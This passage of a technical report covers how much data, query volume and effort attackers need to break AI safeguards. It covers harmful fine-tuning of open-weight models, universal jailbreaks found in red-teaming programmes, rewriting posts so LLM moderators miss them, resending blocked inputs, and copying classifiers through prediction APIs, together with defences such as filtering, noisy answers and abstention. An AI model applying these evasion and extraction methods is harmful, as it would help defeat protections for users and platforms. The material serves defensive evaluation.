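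The results differed a good deal between models and defences. With one defence on Llama 2, harmfulness rose from 0.01 to 0.39 while general ability improved, which is the worst outcome for a defender. With another defence on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.36 at one point, but the model's general accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, so the attacker gained much less. With the same defence on Zephyr, harmfulness never exceeded 0.07, but the defence lowered the model's starting general accuracy from 66% to 43%. Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that this defence would survive a longer attack.

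They attribute the failures to how developers build the defences. After reviewing 15 methods, they concluded that each protects against a limited attacker, such as one who trains for a few steps or makes only small changes to the weights. Developers have to choose that limit before release and can't control how long an attacker trains afterwards.

These curves measure the effect of training time more than the number of examples, because every run used the same 9,000 examples. Hossain and colleagues used only 64 harmful examples to raise Llama 3 70B to 0.93 on the same harmfulness scale and Qwen3 32B to 0.86. That count doesn't reflect the 30 attempts they made on each model to find effective settings.

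The main benchmark covers 21 smaller open models, including five with published defences, and nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved the model's general ability. Every model reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74 under its worst attack.

They also tested two defences against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless examples. After they tuned one of the defences against this attack, it reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one version of Llama 3. When they returned to the full-strength attack, every protected model reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82. Defences like these could still help against accidental damage or an attacker with few examples, but they don't raise the number of examples needed to a level that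 a determined attacker would struggle to collect.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats from the training text. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. In one version, the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8–9% of the total. In another, for the final stage of training, a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This classifier is also a safeguard, but it runs before the model is released, so an attacker can't query it.

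O'Brien and colleagues tested attackers who fine-tuned the filtered models on about 24,500 scientific documents related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still knew substantially less about the subject than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as more than ten times as resistant as models with defences added after training, which in earlier studies had failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects from the filtering.

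They also trained the models on text unrelated to biology. This quickly restored the knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. By the test described earlier, circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from learning it.

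The researchers didn't train beyond 10,000 steps, and they describe the budget as "not a very large amount". Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The examples would probably cost more than the computing. The document collection the researchers used, similar collections for chemistry and cybersecurity, and the accompanying tests had cost over $200,000 in total to create. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble good material. Nobody has measured how the quality of that material affects the result.

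An attacker can also give the model a document instead of fine-tuning it on the contents. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the right passage may gain little from the model, so this failure may matter less than the others.

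O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content didn't consistently resist fine-tuning towards harmful behaviour better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that complying with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small share of documents that a filter can remove. If this is right, filtering can raise the number of examples needed to teach a model a dangerous subject, but not the number needed to make it insult people.

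### An attacker with a million dollars

Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss further with OpenAI's own methods and measured what it could then do, but not how many examples the training needed.

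Additional training easily brought the refusal rate close to 0% while preserving general ability. Adding dangerous skills was harder. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because the researchers had trained it to use a web browser. It still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. On four outside tests, the two models scored about the same on average.

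For cybersecurity, after the model was trained on 264 hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose by an amount within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and a few hundred specialised examples didn't fix them.

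The study also gives some evidence that partial filtering may achieve much less than near-complete removal. OpenAI had cut the text in several biology-related training sets by about half, but the model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, got their results by removing nearly everything they could find on a narrow subject.

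OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the adversarially trained version did not reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better, for example by using more varied training data or better software tools, or by training the model further on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warn that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

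*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical reports for most leading open models include no tampering tests, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little sign that developers thoroughly evaluate their models with the safeguards removed. Fine-tuning tests alone would also miss attacks that need no training examples. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes.

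## Measuring the number for a particular safeguard

The counts so far come from classifiers and models that researchers chose to attack. They are poor estimates for other safeguards, which have different decision boundaries, penalties and attackers. An operator who wants the number for a particular classifier has to test it with automated attacks and paid human attackers.

This section uses the example of an online forum that blocks advertising posts. Its operator wants to know how many labelled examples a spammer needs to get an advertisement through. The forum and its figures are invented.

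### Deciding what counts as success

The operator should define success before testing, because the same test can give very different numbers under different definitions. The forum could count any post that appears, or only posts that still name the product and link to the shop. For the older pair of classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the earlier figure of one serious method per 53,000 queries counts methods that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. Only four of the 13 methods worked on all eight, so counting only those gives one per 174,000 queries.

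An attack can get past the classifier and still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions using two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A harmless test like this shows how much of the model's ability an attacker would get.

Automatic graders need checking by people. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui et al., 2026) used a language model to judge whether rewritten posts that had passed moderation kept their harmful meaning. People checked 438 of these posts and found 356 still harmful, but the grader had recognised only 228 of those. An evaluator relying on that grader would miss more than a third of the successful rewrites and overestimate how many labelled examples an attacker needs.

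The definition also has to cover inputs that pass without any attack. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial classifier, with two downloadable classifiers and five large language models (LLMs) prompted to act as judges. Jev missed 38% of unaltered phishing emails. An attacker needs one query for each of those emails, but a study that starts only from blocked inputs, as this one did, leaves them out.

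Some decisions also change when the same input is sent again. When Li and colleagues resent identical moderation requests, Jev's decision changed 1% of the time and the LLM judges' between 4.8% and 8.6%. If a blocked post had a 5% chance of passing each time, a spammer who sent it 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it through. The evaluator should therefore resend blocked inputs unchanged to measure this effect, then subtract it from the attack method's results.

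### Describing the attacker

An attacker profile records the attacker's existing data, the feedback they see, how many accounts they can get, their skill and their time. The forum's spammer might have 5,000 old spam posts and a downloadable language model, and see only whether a post appears. They can program competently and open 20 accounts a day, and they will give up after a month.

Li and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the classifier's decision, attackers who also know the questions it answers, and attackers who buy access to the same classifier and search privately for inputs that get past it. They treat knowing the questions as the normal case because Jev's developer publishes a recommended set. An operator whose classifier anyone can buy should also test it against private search, because most of that attacker's blocked queries will never reach the operator's system.

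Changing one item in the profile at a time shows which item matters most. If the forum's number barely changes when the spammer doesn't have the 5,000 old posts, the operator needn't worry about who holds such data.

### Running the simulated attackers

A simulated attacker is a program that uses labels the way the attacker in the profile would. For the forum, it trains a surrogate on old posts, picks the advertisements that the surrogate predicts will pass, sends them to the filter, and retrains on the decisions. The evaluator runs it with limits of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Each run is repeated with different random choices because an attacker needs only one success and results can vary, as they did in the fine-tuning tests that failed on only some runs.

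Recording how many labels each run had used when it first succeeded saves work, because a run of 10,000 labels then also shows whether the attack would have succeeded with 1,000. But an attacker who plans around a budget of 100 labels would use them differently from the first 100 of 10,000, so small budgets need their own runs.

Each run should record flagged queries, unflagged queries and labels from other sources separately. The evaluator can then convert these counts into the money and time the attacker needs. Suppose one run succeeds after 7,000 posts, of which the filter blocked 2,100. If the forum closes an account after ten blocked posts, the spammer needs 210 accounts. At 50 cents each, they cost $105, and at 20 new accounts a day, opening them takes 11 days. A limit of 50 posts a day per account would make little difference, because each account lasts only about 33 posts.

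A search also takes longer when the classifier is slower. A search by Li and colleagues covering 50 blocked requests took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05 against Jev, but took about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra, which answers more slowly.

### Runs that never succeed

Suppose the evaluator runs 20 simulated spammers with up to 10,000 labels each. Six succeed, after 1,200, 2,500, 3,100, 4,800, 7,000 and 9,400 labels, and the other 14 run out. Statisticians call those 14 runs censored, because the evaluator knows that each would have needed more than 10,000 labels but not how many more.

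Leaving out the censored runs gives an average of about 4,700 labels, and counting each of them as 10,000 gives 8,400. Both averages are too low, because the first excludes the hardest cases and the second treats them as if they had succeeded at 10,000 labels.

The median is the number of labels by which half the attackers have succeeded. Fewer than ten of the 20 succeeded within 10,000 labels, so the median for these runs is above 10,000. The data don't show how far above. It could be 11,000, or it might not exist if most of these attackers would never succeed.

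A new set of 20 runs might also turn out differently. If half of all such attackers could succeed within 10,000 labels, a sample of 20 would still have six or fewer successes about 6% of the time. The table gives the share of runs that had succeeded at several label budgets, with a 95% confidence interval for the true share.

| Labels spent | Successes out of 20 | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
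| 1,500 | 1 | 5% | 0–25% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 10% | 1–32% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 20% | 6–44% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 30% | 12–54% |

The last range barely includes 50%, so the median is probably above 10,000, but the evaluator can't rule out a lower one. With 50 runs and the same 30% success rate, the range would be 18–45%, and the evaluator could rule out a lower median.

Estimating the median requires an assumption about what happens after 10,000 labels. The simplest is that every label has the same chance of bringing success. The 20 runs used 168,000 labels and produced six successes, or one per 28,000 labels, which puts the median at 28,000 × ln 2, or about 19,400. If the assumption is right, the 95% range is about 9,000 to 53,000. A spammer who learns from each answer would need fewer labels, and one who has run out of new things to try would never succeed.

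Early successes matter more to the forum than the median does. One run in 20 succeeded within 1,500 labels. If 50 spammers each have that 5% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is 92%, and the others can then copy the post that worked.

Some runs stop early for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a server failure. The Kaplan–Meier method allows for this by comparing each success with the number of runs still going at that point. If two of the 14 unsuccessful runs had crashed at 3,000 labels, only 16 runs would have been left when the third success came at 3,100. The estimated share of runs that succeed within 10,000 labels would then be 32.5% instead of 30%. But if a run ends because the spammer has used all the accounts the profile allows, the evaluator should count it as a failure at every larger budget.

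### When no run succeeds

If each attacker succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attackers all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If all n attackers fail, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If all 20 simulated spammers had failed, up to about 15% of such spammers might still succeed. Showing that fewer than 1% succeed takes about 300 runs with no successes. The result applies only to the number of labels tested, so 300 failures with 10,000 labels don't rule out success with 20,000.

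The trials must also be independent. A spammer's 10,000 posts are variations on a few ideas, and if those ideas don't work, all the posts fail together. Putting 200,000 blocked posts from 20 spammers into the formula would suggest a success rate below one in 67,000 per post, but the test contains only 20 independent attempts.

A search that finds nothing can still give a lower bound on the cost of an attack. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested four models for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that work across a whole set of forbidden requests. Here a method had to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost roughly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6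 Sol, and reported the cost for those two as above $14,200.

Reporting a lower limit is the right way to treat a censored result. But if $14,200 is the cost of the failed search, the rule of three supports a lower limit of only a third of that, about $4,700, on the average cost of a success. That is still 17 times the figure for Gemini. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, which combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques.

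### Why the number can be too high

A weak simulated attacker makes a safeguard look strong. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a set of safeguards on a collection of very harmful requests. The safeguards stopped every standard attack, but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for them. FAR.AI found a similar effect of attacker skill. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided attacks produced 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. An evaluator who ran only the random search would have reported many more attacks per success.

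A language model used as the attacker may also refuse the task. Jian and colleagues had three models rewrite harmful posts to get past Gemini 3.1 Pro, the moderator. The share of posts that got through with their meaning intact was 73% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 40% for Qwen3-32B and 12% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's share was so low because it refused, toned the posts down or returned warnings for 79% of the requests. A test with GPT-5.5 as the attacker would mostly have measured how often it complied with the requests.

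Tests that allow only one attempt don't measure how much an attacker learns from being blocked. The main experiment in *EvoHarmBench* used 5,002 harmful posts that had got past moderation on Chinese platforms. Seven leading language models, each prompted to act as a moderator, missed an average of 38.4% of the unchanged posts. After 12 rounds of rewriting in response to the moderator's decisions, 80.3% got through with their harmful meaning still recognisable. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Each round tested one rewriting strategy on a group of 5 to 25 posts, so 12 rounds used at most a few hundred labels per group.

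The model that revised the strategy between rounds also saw the moderator's written reasons, so a spammer who sees only a block would probably need more rounds. But real attackers can start with rewrites that worked against another moderator. Those that Jian and colleagues had developed against one leading moderator got past another between 49% and 55% of the time, with no further queries. If other platforms use similar models, the test should let the simulated attacker practise on those models first.

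The test may also give the attacker different feedback from the real service. Li and colleagues let a simulated attacker make up to eight queries for each of 50 blocked requests. Against Jev, the attacker succeeded on five requests when it saw the classifier's probabilities and four when it saw only the decision. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 with probabilities and 14 with only the decision. Seeing probabilities didn't consistently raise the success rate, but successful searches against Jev took a median of four queries with them and six without.

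When the censored searches are counted, the median is above eight queries under both kinds of feedback. The medians for only the five and four searches that succeeded would suggest that an evaluator who tested with decisions alone would overstate the number by half if the real service returned probabilities. The safest course is to copy the real service's feedback exactly, including any error messages.

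Testing the classifier on its own can also miss failures. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs outside the classifier could let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was, and recommend testing the whole system. The version tested also has to be the version in use. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version.

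### Why the number can be too low

Test accounts often have privileges that attackers lack. The automated attacks that the institute reported in February 2026, for example, used accounts exempt from bans. Their query counts are a fair measure of the classifier's resistance, but an attacker facing bans would have to replace accounts or find a method with fewer flagged queries. An evaluator can estimate the effect of bans by applying the real ban rules to the test's log of flagged queries.

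Testers may also learn more about their progress than an attacker would. In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Constitutional Classifiers, and an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could learn this only by following the answer's instructions, which is much harder and slower. The company also left the classifiers unchanged during the test. In normal operation, it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them to block the attacks those people found.

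A loose definition of success also lowers the number. The most effective change that Li and colleagues tried on moderation requests reversed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks and 9% of Jev's, but it also made each request milder. Allowing the milder requests may have been correct, depending on what the assistant would then have written, which the study did not measure. Counting these reversals as evasions could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that a single query is enough to get past GPT-6 Astra.

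These errors don't cancel predictably. A test that gives its attacker exempt accounts but uses a weak search method could be wrong in either direction. It helps to run the test twice, once with every choice favouring the attacker and once with conditions as close as possible to the real service. If the two numbers are far apart, it is worth testing the conditions that differ one by one.

### Testing with people

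In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They can invent methods that a program would not try, but an evaluator can't test the same person 20 times from a fresh start. Results are usually reported in hours of effort, and the number of queries is often known too.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in their first paid programme spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours, which may have made it too high. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but by the rule of three, treating the hours as independent, the true rate could still have been as high as one per 1,600 hours.

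Anthropic's public test ran for a week in February 2025 and challenged participants to get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. That is one success per 3,700 hours if only the universal jailbreak counts, and one per 925 hours if all four participants count. A single success is weak evidence of a rate. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true rate under the stricter count could be as high as about one per 780 hours at 95% confidence.

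The number of participants equals the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out those who gave up earlier. Leaving them out would make the average participant look more capable.

In an automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts, of which 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against an updated version of the protected one. If each attempt were an independent draw at 4.4%, 16 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. People needed hundreds of thousands of chats because they were looking for a method that worked on every question, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

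Anthropic has since tested newer systems with paid participants. The table uses the counts from Cunningham and colleagues and their definition of a serious method.

| Classifier system | Queries | Serious methods found | Queries per method | Methods that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
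| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The newer systems look better, but the evidence for the size of the improvement is weak. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious methods on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the programme for the last two systems by replacing four of the questions, giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, and moving more of the reward towards methods that worked on everything. The zero in the third row also depends on who took part, since experts outside the programme did break that system.

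Hours spent by unsuccessful attackers should be counted, just as censored runs are. The person who found the one serious method against the final system reported spending 30 hours on it, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30 hours leave out everyone who tried and failed, so 1,736 is a much better estimate of the effort needed per success, although it too is based on only one successful method.

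The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new method. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and expected a novice to need far longer than its experts.

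The time experts need to get past safeguards has not risen evenly. Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it was five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to break. The six hours on GPT-5.5 suggest that safeguards against hacking requests have since improved, at least on that model. More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences, so an operator can't assume that last year's number holds for a new model.

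Most of these times come from one team working on one system, with no repeats to show how much the times vary. They also exclude the experience the team gained on earlier systems. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a time-limited exercise could severely overestimate security against sophisticated attackers, though it may give a good estimate for less capable ones.

Human results are most useful for checking the simulation. If people get an advertisement past the forum's filter with 500 posts and the simulated spammers usually need 10,000, the simulated spammers are too weak. The evaluator can then add the people's method to the simulation and run it enough times to measure how often it works.

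## Revealing less with each answer

If attackers need too few queries, the operator can change how much each answer reveals. The classifier can return a score, only a decision, a decision that is sometimes deliberately wrong, or no decision. The less an attacker learns from each answer, the more queries an attack takes, but honest users also get less useful or less reliable answers.

### Scores and decisions

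Logistic regression is a common linear classifier that returns a probability. It adds up weighted features, as the spam filter does, and converts the total s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An attacker who receives p can recover the total, because s = ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.9, for example, means a total of about 2.2. Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, as an exact score would, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the d weights and the threshold.

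Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using models they had trained on public datasets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy matched the original on every input tested. At Google's prices, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch.

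For the classifier with 100 features, an attacker who sees scores needs an estimated 101 queries, compared with about 920 well-chosen queries without them. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights to over 99.9% agreement took 11,125 queries. When Tramèr and colleagues returned only decisions, their copies still agreed on more than 99% of inputs but took up to 100 times as many queries.

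An operator whose customers need a score can round it. A score rounded to the nearest 0.01 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. The 100-feature copy needs about 660 bits, which sets a minimum of about 100 queries, the same as with the full score. Rounding errors would make a real attack need somewhat more queries. Reporting only "low", "medium" or "high" raises the minimum to about 420 queries, and reporting only the decision raises it to 660.

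### Queries needed per bit revealed

The same reasoning applies to large language models (LLMs), although their replies are much richer than a score. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how many bits an average reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know, a quantity called mutual information. Their estimate is

queries ≈ log₂(1/ε) / bits revealed per query,

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. If each reply reveals 0.01 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, the estimate is about 660 queries. If each reply reveals 0.1 bits, it is about 66.

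The researchers tested this on seven LLMs with three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, getting forbidden answers, and recovering text that the model had been made to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's probabilities for each token needed about a hundred, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the information revealed by each reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that ignored the replies needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern.

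The inverse relationship is better supported than the counts, which come from models without a separate safeguard classifier and from attacks limited to 2,000 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula also can't be a strict minimum in every case, though they present it as one. If a single reply revealed a yes-or-no fact outright, the attacker would need one query, but the formula gives nearly seven for a 1% chance of failure. The formula works best when each reply reveals a small fraction of a bit. Li and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found no consistent benefit from seeing probabilities, but their searches stopped at eight queries, which may be too few for small amounts of extra information to add up.

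### Wrong answers on purpose

An operator who already returns only decisions can make some of them wrong. Suppose the classifier reverses each decision with probability ρ (rho), using a fresh random draw every time. The attacker can send the same input repeatedly and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that if an attack takes q queries with truthful answers, it takes at most

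8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

queries with random errors, where δ is a small allowed chance of failure. The term 1 − 2ρ is the gap between the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones, and halving it quadruples the number of repeats.

With ρ = 0.1, q = 920 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 12.5 and the logarithm is 9.8, so the attacker sends each query about 123 times. That is more than necessary, because the proof uses an inequality that covers every case. With 15 repeats, the exact chance that any of the 920 majority votes is wrong is only 3%.

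Learning algorithms designed for noisy answers need even fewer queries, because they spread them over many inputs instead of working out the correct answer for each input separately. For these algorithms, noise multiplies the number of queries by roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 at ρ = 0.1. The table compares the approaches for 100 features, at $0.0001 per query.

| How the attacker handles 10% wrong answers | Queries | Cost |
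|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers, for comparison | 920 | $0.09 |
| Algorithm designed for noise | about 1,400 | $0.14 |
| Majority of 15 repeats | 13,800 | $1.38 |
| Repeats in the general proof | 113,000 | $11.30 |

The figure for the noise-tolerant algorithm leaves out constants but is plausible. When 10% of answers are wrong, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information, so the minimum number of queries rises from 660 to about 1,250.

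Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured a much larger increase because they used much more noise. Copying their 64-feature classifier cost $0.09 when the answers were truthful, but $3.65 and 36,546 queries when 40% of them were wrong. The two runs used different algorithms, so the 40-fold increase isn't an exact measure of the noise's effect. It is still close to what information theory predicts, since an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 29,000 queries.

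Even that noise costs the attacker less than four dollars, and it would make the classifier too inaccurate to be useful. At ρ = 0.1, the operator blocks one harmless input in ten, about 200 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its 2026 classifiers. The operator also lets through one harmful input in ten, so a spammer who resends a blocked message ten times has a 65% chance of getting it delivered.

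The operator can make the classifier err in one direction only, so that it sometimes blocks harmless inputs but never allows harmful ones. An attacker then knows that every "allowed" answer is correct and needs to repeat only the blocked queries. If the classifier blocks 10% of harmless inputs by mistake, it will block the same harmless input five times in a row only once in 100,000 times. With these repeats, copying the 100-feature classifier would take about 2,800 queries. The number of flagged queries rises about fivefold, from 460 to about 2,350, but honest users also have a tenth of their harmless inputs flagged.

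The operator can also make the errors consistent, so that the same input always gets the same answer and repeating a query reveals nothing new. One way is to compute the error from the text of the message and a secret number. But an attacker can usually get a new chance of a wrong answer by changing the message slightly, for instance by adding a word that doesn't affect the filter's score. Algorithms that never send the same input twice are unaffected. For evasion, consistent errors are worse for the operator, because a harmful message that passes by mistake will keep passing.

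### Randomness concentrated near the boundary

Honest users send few inputs close to the decision boundary, while an attacker using active learning sends most of them there. An operator can therefore try to make its answers unreliable only in that region. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2014. Their method learns a distribution of linear classifiers, chosen so that any classifier drawn from it is accurate, and draws a new one for every query. Nearly all the classifiers agree on inputs far from the boundary, but they disagree close to it, where the answer is little better than random. On 15 datasets, an attacker's copy of the classifier typically had about ten times as much error as when a fixed classifier answered, and the researchers saw no notable loss of accuracy for ordinary users.

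Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this defence against their own attacks, and the attacks failed. They choose inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary, where about half the answers were wrong, so majority voting couldn't recover the correct answers.

An older, simpler method did work. The attacker sends random inputs, adds up those on one side of the boundary, subtracts those on the other, and uses the direction of the result as an estimate of the weights. Most random inputs lie far enough from the boundary to get reliable answers, and the errors on the rest average out. The method needed at most 10,000 queries to get within a distance of 0.1 of the original weights, and about ten million to get within 0.001. At $0.0001 per query, that costs at most $1 and about $1,000 respectively.

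The defence therefore forces the attacker back to passive learning, where each extra digit of precision takes about 100 times as many queries. This matters much more to an attacker who wants an exact copy than to one who needs only a rough surrogate for evasion. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that operators may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying, because anyone can collect correct labels by sending ordinary inputs to an accurate classifier.

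Choosing randomly between classifiers can also help against an attacker who already knows the weights. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes a spam-filter experiment that compared a single classifier with random alternation between two classifiers that used different sets of features. Against the best attack on each defence, the single classifier was 66.1% accurate and the alternating pair was 86.8% accurate. The experiment gave the attacker the classifiers in advance, so it doesn't show how many labels someone would need to find them.

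### Answering "under review"

The classifier can abstain, withholding its decision on some inputs, instead of giving wrong answers. The sender might see a request for more documents, a message to try again later, or a notice that a person will review the case. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, concludes that the operator's choice of which decisions to withhold should depend on whether the attacker already knows the boundary.

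The paper's example is a bank's fraud filter that gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1 and accepts those below a threshold b. The bank is willing to hold 30% of transactions for review. It could choose them at random, holding each with probability 0.3 whatever its score, or it could hold those with scores closest to the threshold. If scores are evenly spread and b is 0.5, these are the transactions with scores between 0.35 and 0.65.

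A fraudster who knows that b is 0.5 wants the bank to accept a transaction scoring 0.49. Under the coin-flip rule, each attempt has a 70% chance of being accepted. Under the near-boundary rule, the bank never accepts it, and the fraudster has to lower the score to 0.35.

Under the near-boundary rule, a held transaction helps a fraudster who doesn't know b to locate it. If the bank holds a transaction scoring 0.4, b must lie between 0.25 and 0.55. Under the coin-flip rule, a held transaction reveals nothing about b. A fraudster who learns from random transactions needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate b to within ε under the coin-flip rule. Gaikwad puts the number under the near-boundary rule on the order of log(1/ε). However, a fraudster who can choose the transactions can locate b under either rule by binary search on the ordinary decisions.

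For classifiers with VC dimension d, when the operator abstains on a share a of inputs, the paper gives these rates for copying the boundary, ignoring constants and smaller factors:

- coin-flip abstention: θ·d·log(1/ε)/(1 − a)
- near-boundary abstention: d·log(1/ε)

The disagreement coefficient θ lies between 1 and 1/ε. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and a = 0.3, the near-boundary rule gives about 460 queries, and the coin-flip rule gives between 660 and 66,000, depending on θ. The top of that range applies to unfavourable combinations of classifier and data. For linear classifiers on well-behaved data, θ doesn't grow as ε shrinks, so the two rules give similar rates.

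The near-boundary rate also requires a band of held inputs no wider than about ε. The bank's band extends 0.15 on each side of the threshold, which is far too wide for a target of 0.01, so the attacker is only guaranteed to get within about 0.15 of b. An attacker who knew the band's exact width could do better by searching for its edge, but Gaikwad regards this as too fragile to rely on. A wide band therefore also offers some protection against learning.

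The large gap between the two rates probably applies only to attackers who have to learn from ordinary traffic. The proof of the near-boundary rate uses a binary search along each of d directions, in which every ordinary decision halves the remaining interval. An attacker who can submit any input can run the same search against coin-flip abstention by resending each query that the operator holds, which takes about 1.4 times as many queries when a = 0.3.

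### What the abstention experiments measured

Gaikwad tested the idea on seven classification tasks, using logistic regression as the target and random queries. One attacker received only decisions, while another also received counterfactuals, each being the nearest input on the other side of the boundary. The table shows how many times more queries the attacker without counterfactuals needed to make a copy with 2% error.

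| Task | Features | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Income, from survey data | 68 | more than 25 |
| Type of question | 384 | 40 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 384 | 200 |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 200 |
| Sports news | 384 | about 5 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 784 | about 5 |
| Photo of a T-shirt or a pullover | 784 | about 10 |

On the income data, a copy made with 1,000 queries had 2.4% error using decisions alone, 0.6% using a published active-learning attack, and 0.1% using counterfactuals.

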